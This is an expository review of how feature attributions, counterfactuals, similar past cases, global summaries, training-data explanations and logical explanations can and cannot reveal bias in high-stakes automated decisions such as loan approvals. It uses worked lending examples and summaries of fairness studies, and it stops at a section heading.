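# Explanations and Documentation of Model Limits as Tools for Detecting Bias in High-Stakes Automated Decisions

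## What is bias in an automated decision, and why is it hard to see?

In an automated decision, a computer program turns facts about a person into a score, ranking or verdict that either settles the person's case or strongly influences the decision about it. The decision is high-stakes when it affects someone's money, work, liberty or health. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) lists bail, extra medical care, loan approvals and job shortlists among the current uses. Most such programs today are machine-learning models, which means a computer fits the decision rule to records of past cases instead of a person writing it by hand. The rule is fitted to predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay.

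A protected attribute is a characteristic that law or ethics forbids as a basis for unequal treatment. American lending law, for example, covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and receipt of income from public assistance. A disparity is a difference in decision outcomes between groups that differ in a protected attribute. It is bias if the legitimate purpose of the decision does not justify it, and people often disagree about that even when they agree on the size of the disparity.

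Direct bias arises when a model uses the protected attribute itself. Indirect bias reaches a group through proxies, which are permitted inputs, such as a postcode or a career gap, that carry information about the attribute. Deleting the attribute from the data therefore does little good. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) reject this "fairness through unawareness" because of "redundant encodings", which are ways to predict the attribute from the other inputs.

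Legislators and courts draw a similar line. The EU's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which is still in force, defines direct discrimination as treating a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Discrimination is indirect when an apparently neutral rule puts people of some origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The corresponding American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. The US Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims in employment and housing but has never ruled on them in credit.

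Whether an unexplained gap in loan approvals is unlawful now depends on where the lender operates and on what the courts decide. In its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) concluded that the federal credit act does not authorise disparate-impact claims, reversing a position that regulators had held since the 1970s. The rule took effect in July 2026. Two organisations sued in October to undo it, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which helps to represent them. Some states, including California and Massachusetts, keep strict anti-discrimination rules of their own, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

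### How bias gets in

A bank might use a model to decide on small personal loans for two groups of applicants, A and B, who differ in a protected attribute. The decisions can disadvantage group B even if nobody at the bank wishes it any harm.

Bias can start with the target, the outcome the model predicts. The bank wants to know who will repay, but its records contain only payments and dates, so someone has to choose which pattern of payments counts as "repaid". If they choose "never more than 30 days late", the model will mark down borrowers who pay late but in full. This is likely to affect group B more if its members more often have irregular wages. Other fields have the same problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, note that risk tools in criminal courts estimate future arrest, and arrests depend on where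 the police patrol as well as on who offends. A well-known hospital algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were.

The data can also cause bias. If the bank has lent mostly to group A, the model has few examples of how people in group B behave, so its predictions for them will be poor. A short credit history might signal an unreliable borrower in group A but a recent immigrant in group B, and the model will apply group A's pattern to both. The bank also finds out who repays only among the people it approves. If it wrongly refuses a good borrower, the mistake never appears in its records, so the next version of the model can't learn from it.

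Inputs matter because they can act as proxies for group membership. Postcode is the usual example, but a model can also combine several harmless-looking inputs into a reasonably accurate prediction of a person's group. In Kleinberg and colleagues' mathematical model, the scoring rule has no access to a person's group, but they point out that such a rule can still be biased between groups.

Bias can also enter after the model produces a score, when someone sets the cut-off or overrides it. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that in courts and hospitals, the score is usually one input to a human expert's decision. In lending, a loan officer who waives the cut-off mainly for applicants who seem familiar can create a gap between groups that is not in the model.

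### One bank, three measures

Suppose the bank receives 500 applications from each group, and we know which applicants would repay a loan. A real bank could not know this about the people it refused.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Would repay | 300 | 250 |
| Approved | 300 | 210 |
| Approved and would repay | 255 | 175 |
| **Approval rate** | 60% | 42% |
| **Approval rate among those who would repay** | 85% | 70% |
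| **Repayment rate among the approved** | 85% | 83% |

Demographic parity means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups: P(approved | A) = P(approved | B). The bank fails this test because its approval rates for the two groups are 60% and 42%. Hardt and colleagues also mention the "80% rule" from the legal literature, a rule of thumb that a group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the other's. The bank fails this test too, since the ratio between its rates is 0.70.

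Equal opportunity, a measure Hardt and colleagues introduced, means equal rates of favourable decisions among the people in each group who merit them. In their loan example, people who would repay should have the same chance of getting a loan whichever group they belong to, or P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B). The bank approves 255 of the 300 good borrowers in group A (85%) and 175 of the 250 in group B (70%), so it turns away 15% of good borrowers in group A and 30% in group B.

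Among the people who got loans, 255 of 300 in group A repay (85%), as do 175 of 210 in group B (83%). Popoola and Sheppard call equality on this measure predictive parity, and the bank comes very close to it. A manager who reviewed the loan book would see the two groups repaying at almost the same rate and might sincerely report that the model is fair.

A bank can compute approval rates from its decisions and each applicant's group. Of the two measures that take repayment into account, it can fully compute only the reassuring one, repayment among approved applicants, which requires just the outcomes it already collects and a record of each customer's group. Computing equal opportunity requires knowing what the refused applicants would have done. Hardt and colleagues assume data that contain the decision, the true outcome and the protected attribute for everyone, but a lender lacks the true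 outcome for refused applicants, the people whose treatment is in question. These outcomes can be estimated, for instance from how refused applicants fared with other lenders, but only if someone is willing to make the effort.

The bank cannot satisfy every measure at once when repayment rates differ between the groups. Even with perfect foresight, approving everyone who would repay and nobody else, it would approve 60% of group A and 50% of group B. Equal opportunity and predictive parity would hold exactly, but demographic parity would fail. Hardt and colleagues count this against demographic parity, and they also object that a lender can meet it while serving one group badly. For example, if the bank kept its present decisions for group A and picked 300 people from group B by lottery, approval rates would match at 60%. But only half of group B's borrowers would repay, and 40% of its applicants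 who would have repaid would be rejected.

Fairness criteria can conflict even without demographic parity. Suppose the bank used the same approval rates in group B as in group A, approving 85% of those who would repay and 22.5% of those who would not. It would approve about 213 good borrowers and 56 bad ones in group B, and 79% of them would repay, against 85% in group A. The rate is lower only because a larger share of group B's applicants would not repay. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a general version for scores, using three conditions. A score must mean the same thing in both groups (about 80% of people with a score of 80% repay), people who would repay must have the same average score in both, and so must people who would not repay. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same underlying repayment rate, and a weaker version of the theorem shows that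 they cannot come close to holding in other cases. The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, was about this conflict.

The theorem does little to excuse this bank, though. If it approved 250 people in group B of whom 212 or 213 would repay, it would match group A almost exactly on both equal opportunity and the repayment rate among those approved. To do that, it would need a model that separates good from bad risks in group B more accurately than the present one, and whether the available data permit that is an empirical question. Hardt and colleagues see it as a merit of their measure that the burden of poor prediction shifts from the group to the decision-maker, who then has a reason to get better data.

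### What one applicant can see

An applicant can see hardly any of this. If the bank refuses someone in group B who would have repaid, the refusal is consistent with even-handed treatment, because the bank also refuses 45 people in group A who would have repaid. Even an applicant who knew that the bank refuses 40% of group A would learn little from one refusal letter about whether group B fares worse. A refusal is only about one and a half times as likely at group B's actual rate of 58% as it would be at 40%.

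Applicants can't reliably detect a gap of this size by comparing results with a few friends. By a standard sample-size calculation, an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level requires about 120 decisions from each group. A bank, a regulator or a well-connected researcher can collect that many, but applicants mostly deal with the system individually, and those it approves have no reason to ask how it treated others.

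Giving the applicant a reason for the refusal would not change this. "Your credit history is too short" may be true of the applicant and equally true of people the bank refused in group A. The gap appears only when a thousand decisions are looked at together, so an explanation of one decision does not show it.

### Detecting, tracing and judging

Finding bias requires three tasks: detecting a disparity, tracing its cause, and judging whether it is justified. Each task needs different evidence, and much of the trouble with using explanations to remedy bias arises when people treat evidence for one task as though it settled another.

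Outcome statistics can reveal a disparity between groups but can't trace its cause. Computing them requires the decisions, the groups and, for some measures, the true outcomes, but not access to the model, which is very useful when its owner keeps it secret. Three hypothetical banks could all produce the table above for different reasons. The first bank's model subtracts points for neighbourhoods where members of group B live. The second has so few past borrowers from group B that its scores for them are unreliable, and many good applicants fall below the cut-off. The third gives great weight to debt relative to income, and applicants from group B carry more debt. Hardt and colleagues proved the general point that situations people would judge quite differently can share the same joint statistics of decision, outcome and group, in which case no test that uses only those statistics can tell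 them apart.

Explanations can help trace bias to its source. A feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to an output, might show that postcode lowers scores at the postcode bank and that debt lowers them at the debt bank. It would be less useful at the thin-data bank, where the problem is what is missing from the training records. Explanations can also reveal unequal treatment that doesn't change approval rates, and that a comparison of approvals would therefore miss. In a hypothetical example from Popoola and Sheppard, two applicants who differ only in their group both get the loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income.

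An explanation can identify a disputed rule and a statistic can measure its effect, but neither can determine whether the rule is justified. Suppose a bank relies on debt relative to income, and this rule rejects a larger share of good borrowers in group B than in other groups. Whether the bank should be allowed to use the rule depends on how well it predicts default, whether another rule would predict as well with less harm to the group, and what the law permits. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give a legitimate business purpose against the harm, and reasonable people will differ.

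Documentation can help with all three jobs. If the bank publishes a disaggregated evaluation, meaning test results reported separately for each group, readers can detect the disparity without running their own test. A note on which past borrowers the developers used would point towards the thin data. A note on why they kept a contested input, and which alternatives they tried, is the sort of evidence that judging requires. But a document contains only what somebody measured and chose to write down. If the bank had published only repayment figures for approved applicants, every figure would have been correct, but no reader would have found the gap.

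Researchers often blur these jobs. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) reviewed research that credits explanations with making automated decisions fairer. They searched in September 2022 and found 1,003 records, which they filtered to 122 articles and then extended to 175 by following citations. They sorted the articles' claims into seven types: that explanations help achieve fairness in general, let people report on fairness as formulas define it, let them analyse the sources of unfairness, let them reduce it, inform human judgement of fairness, make people feel that decisions are fair, and let people build their own ideas of fairness into a system.

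Reporting, analysing sources and informing judgement correspond roughly to detecting, tracing and judging. In the survey's reference lists, 61 articles support the claim about reporting and 10 criticise it, while 44 support the claim about analysing sources and 2 criticise it. The claim about informing judgement is the most evenly disputed, with 48 articles supporting it and 39 criticising it (some articles appear on both sides). So explanations have received the least scrutiny for tracing, where they are most promising, and not much more for detecting, where outcome statistics work better.

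The survey does not count how many articles are confused, but the typical method behind the claim about reporting shows what the confusion is. Researchers use an explanation to check whether a model relies on a protected attribute, find that it hardly does, and report that the model is fair. One article that Deck and colleagues quote defines a fair algorithm as one that makes no explicit use of protected features. Another treats a low importance score for these features as a guarantee of demographic parity. Both treat partial evidence about what drives the model as if it settled whether a disparity exists.

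Deck and colleagues reply that low importance for group membership is neither necessary nor sufficient for parity between groups. The lending example shows why it is not sufficient. If the bank removes group membership from its model, any sensible attribution method will give it a contribution of zero, but approval rates may well stay at 60% and 42% because the model still uses postcode, which is correlated with group membership. According to the survey, popular methods such as SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide an output among the inputs, do not account for such correlations.

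A model that uses a protected attribute can be fairer than one that ignores it. Hardt and colleagues propose repairing an unequal model by setting a different cut-off for each group, so that good borrowers in both have the same chance of a loan. The repaired system uses the protected attribute openly, so an auditor who checked only for reliance on that attribute would fail it and pass the model that refuses 30% of group B's good borrowers. Deck and colleagues give a more realistic example from college admissions, where some applicants can afford coaching and a second attempt at the entrance test and others cannot. The same score may then predict different things in different groups, and taking group into account can make the model fairer. Whether the law allows such a repair is a separate question about how to judge the system.

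Four of the seven claims concern what explanations enable humans to do, yet only 29 of the 175 articles report a study with human subjects. The rest test methods on datasets, review other articles or argue from principle.

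## Which kinds of explanation can reveal bias, and how does each work?

Whether an explanation can reveal bias depends first on what it contains. Most explanations of automated decisions are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model's training. These methods compute quite different things, and the differences are easy to see in a rule small enough to check by hand.

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants on their income and on the length of any career gap:

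score = 50 + 4 × income (in £10,000s) − 3 × career gap (in years)

The lender approves everyone who scores at least 58. The average applicant earns £30,000, has a gap of one year and scores 59. The lender refuses another applicant, who also earns £30,000 but has a gap of three years and scores 53. The lender records each applicant's sex, but the rule does not use it. In practice the model would often be a black box, meaning its rule is secret or too complex to follow, so many explanation methods use only its inputs and outputs.

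### Feature attribution

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximates a black box in the neighbourhood of one case. The program makes many altered copies of the case, for instance with slightly more income or a slightly shorter gap, and runs each copy through the black box. Copies that closely resemble the original get more weight. The program then fits a simple model to the results, often a weighted sum of the inputs, and presents its weights as the explanation. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the fitting step as follows:

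explanation(x) = the g that minimises Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, g is a candidate simple model, z is an altered copy, π(z) is that copy's weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The lender's score is already a weighted sum, so LIME would recover it (apart from any effect of the penalty) as plus 4 points per £10,000 and minus 3 per year of gap. LIME could fail completely if it explained the decision instead of the score. Someone has to choose how wide the neighbourhood is, and if every copy stayed within £3,000 and three months of the applicant, none would reach 58, all would be refused, and the fitted line would be flat.

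SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the average score and divides the difference between that and the applicant's score among the inputs. To do so it reveals the inputs one at a time, records how the expected score changes at each step, and averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

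F is the full set of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i. The term v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. The lender's rule has two inputs, so there are two orders. If income comes first, the expected score stays at 59 because the applicant's income is average, and the gap then lowers it to 53. If the gap comes first, it lowers the expected score to 53, and income changes nothing. The contributions are therefore 0 for income and −6 for the gap. For any weighted sum of unrelated inputs, each input's contribution is simply weight × (value − average), which for the gap is −3 × (3 − 1) = −6.

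The zero means that this applicant's income is average, not that the lender ignores income. A richer applicant would get a positive number from the same rule.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The contributions must add up to the model's output, a missing input must get zero, and an input's contribution must not fall when the model changes so that the input matters more. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee this. Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation, because the number of sets of inputs doubles with every added input and passes a million at 20 inputs, so analysts mostly use approximations. One of them, KernelSHAP, is a LIME-style fit with weights chosen so that it yields Shapley values.

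### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes how a case would have had to differ for the decision to change. The refused applicant, for example, would have got the loan with a gap of at most 1.33 years, or with an income of at least £42,500.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search for such statements into an optimisation problem. For a case x and a desired output y′, the program looks for an altered case x′ that minimises

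λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term pulls the altered case towards the desired output, and the second keeps it close to the original. The program raises λ until the output is near enough to the target. As a first choice of distance, they suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, which is how far people typically lie from the median, and adding up the results. This favours explanations that change only one or two inputs.

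The choice of distance measure can determine whether an applicant learns about a disputed input. Suppose people typically differ from the median by £10,000 in income and by one year in career gap. The income change then counts as 1.25 and the gap change as 1.67, so a letter with only the nearest counterfactual would include income and leave out the gap. If incomes typically differed by only £5,000, the income change would count as 2.5, and the same applicant, under the same decision rule, would be told about the gap instead.

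Counterfactuals can expose direct bias. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then searched for the smallest change that would give each of five students an average prediction. Changing the exam score was enough for the three white students, but for the two Black students the nearest counterfactual also changed their race to white. The search at first produced meaningless values for race, part-way between the two codes in the data or beyond them, so the researchers ran it once with race fixed at each code and kept the closer result.

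The same network scored the white students and also took their race as an input, but none of their counterfactuals changes race. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes race shows that the decision depended on it, but the absence of such a change does not show that race was irrelevant. They also expected large-scale statistics to reveal systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions do.

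### The same rule across two groups

Suppose that half the lender's applicants are women and half are men, and that both groups have the same average income. The women's career gaps average 1.8 years and the men's 0.2 years. Changing the sex on an applicant's record doesn't change the score, so the lender passes the simplest test for direct bias. But women score 56.6 on average and men 61.4, and the career gap accounts for the entire 4.8-point difference. The lender refuses a woman with the average income and career gap for her sex but approves the corresponding man.

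The refused applicant's explanation doesn't reveal this, because a man with the same income and career gap would get the same −6 from SHAP and the same counterfactuals. Averaging the SHAP values by group reveals the pattern. The gap contributes −2.4 for women and +2.4 for men, while income contributes nothing for either. An analyst could also infer the pattern from a single explanation if they knew that women have longer career gaps. Both methods need information about the groups, so indirect bias is easy to miss in a single case. Neither method establishes whether the lender may use career gaps.

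Averaging can also hide a disparity. Analysts often average the absolute size of contributions to see which inputs matter most. If every woman had a gap of 1.8 years and every man a gap of 0.2, the average absolute contribution would be 2.4 for both sexes.

There is one way for a proxy's link with sex to show up in a single SHAP explanation, but it can easily mislead. Lundberg and Lee, like Popoola and Sheppard, define v(S) as the average score among people who share the known inputs, but analysts commonly simplify by treating the inputs as unrelated. Suppose an analyst lists sex as a third input with a weight of zero, and income has no connection with sex or career gap. Under the simplification, sex gets 0 and the gap −6. Under Lundberg and Lee's definition, learning that the applicant is a woman lowers the expected score from 59 to 56.6 before anything is known about her gap, so sex gets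 −1.2 and the gap −4.8. A man with an identical record would get +1.2 for sex and −7.2 for the gap. Someone who saw only the −1.2 might well wrongly accuse the lender of using sex directly.

In *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) compared explanations across groups on real data. They trained models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using a much-studied US census dataset from 1994 and 2023 census data for California and Louisiana. They then averaged LIME and SHAP explanations for 50 or 100 people in each group and outcome category.

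In the 1994 data, the model predicted a high income for men more often than for women, by 16.5 percentage points. Retraining it without the sex field reduced the gap only to 15.2 points. SHAP showed that, in place of sex, the model now relied more on marital status and on "relationship", a field for a person's role in the household that has values such as husband and wife. The newer data have no relationship field, which may be why removing sex reduced the gap more there, from 10.8 to 6.4 points in California and from 25.6 to 12.9 in Louisiana.

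LIME and SHAP gave different estimates of how much sex mattered in the original models. The figures below show the difference between men and women in the average contribution of sex, among people with favourable predictions.

| Data | Difference in favourable predictions (points) | Fall when sex is removed (points) | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16.5 | 1.3 | 0.132 | 0.014 |
| California 2023 | 10.8 | 4.4 | 0.116 | 0.076 |
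| Louisiana 2023 | 25.6 | 12.7 | 0.216 | 0.194 |

LIME ranks the datasets in the same order as the disparity in outcomes. SHAP puts the 1994 data last, and its ranking matches the third column, which shows how much of the disparity disappeared when the model could no longer use sex as an input. With only three datasets this could be luck, but it fits the idea that most of the 1994 disparity ran through proxies. An auditor who looked only at SHAP's figure for sex would have thought the 1994 model the least worrying of the three.

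SHAP did worse for race. The SHAP difference between white and Black people changed sign, from −0.092 in the 1994 data to 0.085 in Louisiana, although both models favoured white people.

Papanikou and colleagues also compared counterfactuals, and found that those for women changed sex more often than those for men, by 43 percentage points in the 1994 data and by 10 and 16 points in the newer sets. For race the differences were larger, between 52 and 66 points. The researchers then computed each group's "burden", the average distance between people with unfavourable predictions and their counterfactuals. In the 1994 data it was 5.11 for women against 3.91 for men, and 5.62 for Black people against 4.05 for white people. Burden can reveal the use of proxies as well as direct use of sex or race, so at the lender it would show that women were on average further from approval. However, among people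 in Louisiana whom the model had wrongly given an unfavourable prediction, the average distance was longer for men.

### Attributions as an alarm for single decisions

An auditor could also use attributions to flag individual decisions that look suspicious, rather than to compare groups. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested this on models that judge whether online comments are toxic. They measured bias in each prediction by swapping the words for one group with those for another, such as "black" with "white", and recording how much the model's probability changed. They then ran 16 variants of attribution methods on the original comments and checked whether comments with large attributions on the identity words also had large changes in probability.

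The methods varied greatly. The table gives their correlations with the yardstick for race on BERT, an older language model trained for the task, and on Qwen3-4B, a small chat model from 2025 that was only prompted.

| Attribution method | How it scores a word | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute | Change in output when the word is hidden | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention | Weight the network puts on the word | 0.62 | 0.14 |
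| Gradient, L2 | Sensitivity of the output to the word's numerical code | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| KernelSHAP | Approximate Shapley value | 0.21 | 0.02 |

KernelSHAP, from the best-known family, was nearly useless on the newer model, but the best methods could work as a screen. Wang and colleagues flagged the half of Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions with the highest gradient scores. Swapping the group changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in that half and 0.09 in the rest. Asking Qwen3-4B whether stereotypes had influenced its answer produced only 86 flags, mostly on the wrong comments.

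The auditor does not need a complete list of identity words. For gender, five pronouns worked about as well as a vocabulary of 222 words for each sex.

But this tests only for direct bias, and the benchmark, swapping the words and rerunning the model, is itself an easier way to find it. Anyone who can run that swap test has little need for an attribution. When Wang and colleagues tried to pick the fairest of several models, no attribution method consistently matched running the swap test on a few hundred comments. For Qwen3-4B and related models, the swap test ranked the candidates perfectly. Attributions also predicted no better than chance which models would have the largest differences in error rates between groups. Measuring those differences directly on the small validation sample did no better, so the failure isn't due only to the attributions.

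The study by Wang and colleagues also undermines a common reason for trusting an explanation method. Papanikou and colleagues replaced the inputs that each method ranked highest with average values, saw predictions drop faster than under a random ranking, and took this as evidence that the rankings can be trusted to some extent. Wang and colleagues ran a similar check and found no clear link between a method's score and its ability to detect bias. On BERT, DecompX scored 16.08 on how much predictions dropped when its top-ranked words were removed, while absolute occlusion scored only 0.79. Yet occlusion was much better at detecting bias, with a correlation of 0.66 against 0.40. A method that is good at finding what drives predictions in general can still be poor at measuring the influence of the few words that matter for fairness.

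### Similar past cases

A case-based explanation shows the applicant a few similar past cases and how they ended. As with counterfactuals, the program needs a measure of distance, but it picks the nearest real people on file instead of constructing an imaginary one. The refused applicant might see five people with incomes of £28,000 to £32,000 and career gaps of two and a half to three and a half years. The lender would have refused all of them, since the best possible score in that range is 55.3.

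This can expose direct bias in a form that lawyers will recognise. If the five cases included a man with a nearly identical record who got a loan, the applicant could point to him as someone in a comparable situation whom the lender had treated better. It could also reveal that a human loan officer waives the cut-off for some people, which an explanation of the model alone would not show.

The matching can hide indirect bias, however. If similarity includes the career gap, the program compares women who have long gaps with the few men who also have them, and the lender looks consistent. If the program matched on income alone, the nearest cases would include many men with short gaps and approved loans. Whoever defines similarity therefore determines whether the comparison can show that the career gap is a problem. Treating past decisions as a standard is also risky, because a refusal that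 is consistent with earlier biased refusals is still biased.

### Global summaries

The methods so far explain one case at a time. A global summary describes how a model behaves over all cases. A common version is the partial dependence curve, which sets one input to the same value for everybody, averages the resulting scores, and repeats this for other values:

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(person i with the input set to v)

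For the lender, the curve for the career gap is 62 − 3 × gap, the one for income is 47 + 4 × income, and the one for sex is flat at 59. These curves are a good way to find disputed inputs because an auditor can see the penalty for career gaps without waiting for an applicant with a long one. However, they don't show who has the long gaps.

Averaging over everyone can also hide bias, because opposite effects cancel out. Suppose the lender's model subtracted 3 points from women's scores for each year of career gap and added 3 points to men's. With equal numbers of women and men, the average curve for career gap would be flat, as though the model ignored it, even though the model would discriminate heavily against women. Separate curves for women and men would reveal this. Another global method, the surrogate, fits a short, readable model to the black box's outputs over the whole population.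 The surrogate can match the black box well overall but badly for a small group.

Image models have no simple list of inputs, so researchers have tried summaries based on concepts. In one method, TCAV, the auditor collects example images of a concept and tests whether it influences a label. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) examined TCAV and Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of a picture that drove a label. It concluded that both methods could detect only very strong biases, gave poor estimates of the resulting differences in performance, and sometimes suggested bias in unbiased models. An auditor also has to think of the right concept beforehand, and a bias that affects the whole picture, such as poor lighting, is hard to represent or notice.

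### Explanations of the training data

Some explanations describe a model's training data. The simplest is a table of how strongly each input correlates with the protected attribute. Papanikou and colleagues found that sex was highly correlated with marital status, relationship and occupation in the 1994 census data, and mainly with occupation in the newer data. The lender could find the 1.6-year difference between women's and men's career gaps in the same way, before building any model. Such a table shows which inputs could act as proxies, but an explanation of the model is needed to show which of them do.

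More ambitious methods trace a decision back to particular records. The influence of record i on a score is the change that results from training without it:

influence of i on x = f trained on all records (x) − f trained on all records except i (x)

Retraining once per record usually takes far too much computation, so programs approximate the answer, and auditors may prefer to test whole batches of records. If leaving out one branch's records cut the lender's penalty from 3 points per year of gap to 1 and changed nothing else, the refused applicant would score 59 and get the loan, and the average difference between women and men would shrink from 4.8 points to 1.6. The auditor would want to know what happened at that branch. Perhaps its staff recorded agreed payment breaks during parental leave as missed payments.

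Explanations that measure how individual training records affected a decision come closer than any other kind to identifying a cause that somebody could fix. But they can only assess records that exist, so they cannot reveal what a lender would have learned from people it turned away. They are also poor at detecting a mistake that affects all the records, such as a badly chosen definition of repayment, because removing any one record would make little difference.

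### Logical explanations

A logical explanation, which researchers also call abductive, is a list of facts about a person that guarantees the decision whatever else is true of them. The list must also be minimal, so that dropping any fact from it breaks the guarantee. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, build a framework for finding proxies on this idea. In their notation, a set of facts XP explains decision d if

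for every possible person x′: if XP is true of x′, then Δ(x′) = d

where Δ is the model. To find such a list, the program starts with everything known about the person and tries removing one fact at a time. If somebody who shares the remaining facts could get a different decision, the fact goes back in.

For the refused applicant, the program starts with sex, income and career gap. It removes sex, because anyone with this income and gap is refused. It keeps income because a person with the same gap and an income of £50,000 would score 61, and it keeps the gap because a person with the same income and no gap would score 62. The explanation is therefore an income of £30,000 and a career gap of three years.

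The guarantee lets this method test exactly for direct bias. Changing the protected attribute changes a decision if and only if every minimal explanation of that decision includes the attribute. If even one person's decision has a minimal explanation that includes the attribute, the model treats somebody differently because of it. The lender passes both tests.

Sonna and Grastien add background knowledge, meaning constraints that all real people satisfy, to catch proxies. An explanation then counts as proxy discrimination if it leaves out the protected attribute but every real person it fits belongs to the same group. Their example uses a simplified German credit dataset with ten yes-or-no inputs. A man called Yahya gets a good credit rating, and the explanation for his rating includes that he is single and wants to buy a car, but not his sex. The data contain no single women borrowing for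 a car, so the explanation could apply only to men.

They also proved that, where background knowledge permits a proxy for the protected attribute, two models can make the same decision about every real person even though only one passes a test that swaps that attribute. The models differ only in how they would treat people whose combination of attributes is impossible according to the background knowledge.

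The next step in the framework is to check whether Yahya's explanation has a counterpart for women. It does, because a woman who is not single and gives the same answers on age, savings and loan duration also gets a good rating. Sonna and Grastien therefore class the decision as biased by proxy but fair, and suggest that fairness may sometimes require a model to take group membership into account. That verdict depends on the analyst's earlier choice about which inputs mean the same thing for both sexes and which need translating, which can't be derived from logic alone.

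Much also depends on the background knowledge, because a combination missing from a dataset may exist outside it. For example, another applicant in the same paper, Hawa, is a single woman who wants to buy a car. The framework is a proof of concept on a very small model and has not been tested at large scale.

A more basic difficulty is that most proxies are only partly linked to a protected trait. Three-year career gaps are more common among women at the lender, but if even one man has the same income and gap, the explanation fits both sexes and the framework finds no proxy. It would detect a field like "husband" but miss the career gap. One remedy is to widen the explanation into a rule that also guarantees refusal, such as "an income of at most £30,000 and a gap of more than 1.33 years", and count how many women and men it covers, but this again requires the auditor to compare groups.

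| Kind of explanation | Bias it exposes | Bias it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (LIME, SHAP) | Direct use of a protected attribute; proxies, if someone compares average contributions by group | Proxies in a single case; opposite effects on two groups, if someone averages absolute values |
| Counterfactual | Direct use, if the nearest change involves the protected attribute; a longer road to approval for one group | Direct use, if some other change is nearer; proxies in a single case |
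| Similar past cases | Different outcomes for matching people, including those due to staff | Proxies that are part of the matching; bias that past decisions share |
| Global summary | Disputed inputs and their overall effect | Which group an input hurts; effects that cancel between groups |
| Training data | Possible proxies; faulty or skewed records | Missing records; errors common to all records; bias added after training |
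| Logical | Direct use, with certainty; proxies that occur in only one group | Proxies that are merely more common in one group |

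## Do people notice bias when they are shown explanations?

An explanation can contain clear evidence of bias without changing the decision, because the reader may miss the evidence, or see it and follow the model anyway. Suppose a loan officer uses a model that marks women down, and sees a chart with each recommendation showing what raised and lowered the score. The officer might conclude that the model is unfair, might be able to say who loses out, and might approve more of the women it wrongly turns down.

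Studies often treat these three outcomes as one, but each can occur without the others. An officer may call the model unfair because it uses age, without noticing that it disadvantages women. Another may know that it disadvantages women and still defer to it. An officer who ignores half the recommendations and guesses instead will approve women and men at more similar rates than the model does, without having noticed any bias.

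### Judging a model unfair

Early experiments mostly asked people for their opinions. In *Explaining Models* (2019), Dodge, Liao and colleagues showed 160 American online crowd workers a model's predictions about whether criminal defendants would re-offend. The researchers had trained the model on the data behind the COMPAS dispute and included race as an input. For each of six defendants, the workers rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the software had made its prediction fairly.

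Each worker saw one of four kinds of explanation. Two described the model as a whole. One listed the inputs with plus and minus signs for their weights, and the other gave the share of past defendants of the same age, race and so on who had the predicted outcome. The other two concerned the individual defendant. One gave a counterfactual, and the other gave the share of matching past defendants who had the predicted outcome.

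The researchers built in unfairness at two levels. Some workers saw a model trained on the raw data, and others saw one trained on data adjusted to weaken the influence of race. Two of each worker's six defendants had predictions that could flip if their recorded race changed. The researchers found only 23 such defendants among about 1,000 test cases, all of them borderline.

Workers rated the raw-data model as less fair than the adjusted one, and they gave much clearer low ratings to predictions that depended on race. Explanations of single cases widened the gap in ratings between those predictions and the rest, and the counterfactual explanation widened it most. The evidence that the explanation styles differed was weak (p = 0.07), but it grew stronger when the researchers accounted for each worker's existing view on using race to predict crime. About a third of the workers considered this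 use of race fair or were neutral. These workers did not rate the raw-data model as less fair than the adjusted one, and it did not bother them to read that a defendant would have had a better prediction if he had been white.

A counterfactual that mentions race states the bias outright, so for these explanations the experiment measured whether people objected to the bias rather than whether they noticed it. Workers also made their own prediction before they saw the software's and did not revise it afterwards, so nobody knows whether a low rating would have led them to treat a defendant differently.

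### Deciding with a biased model

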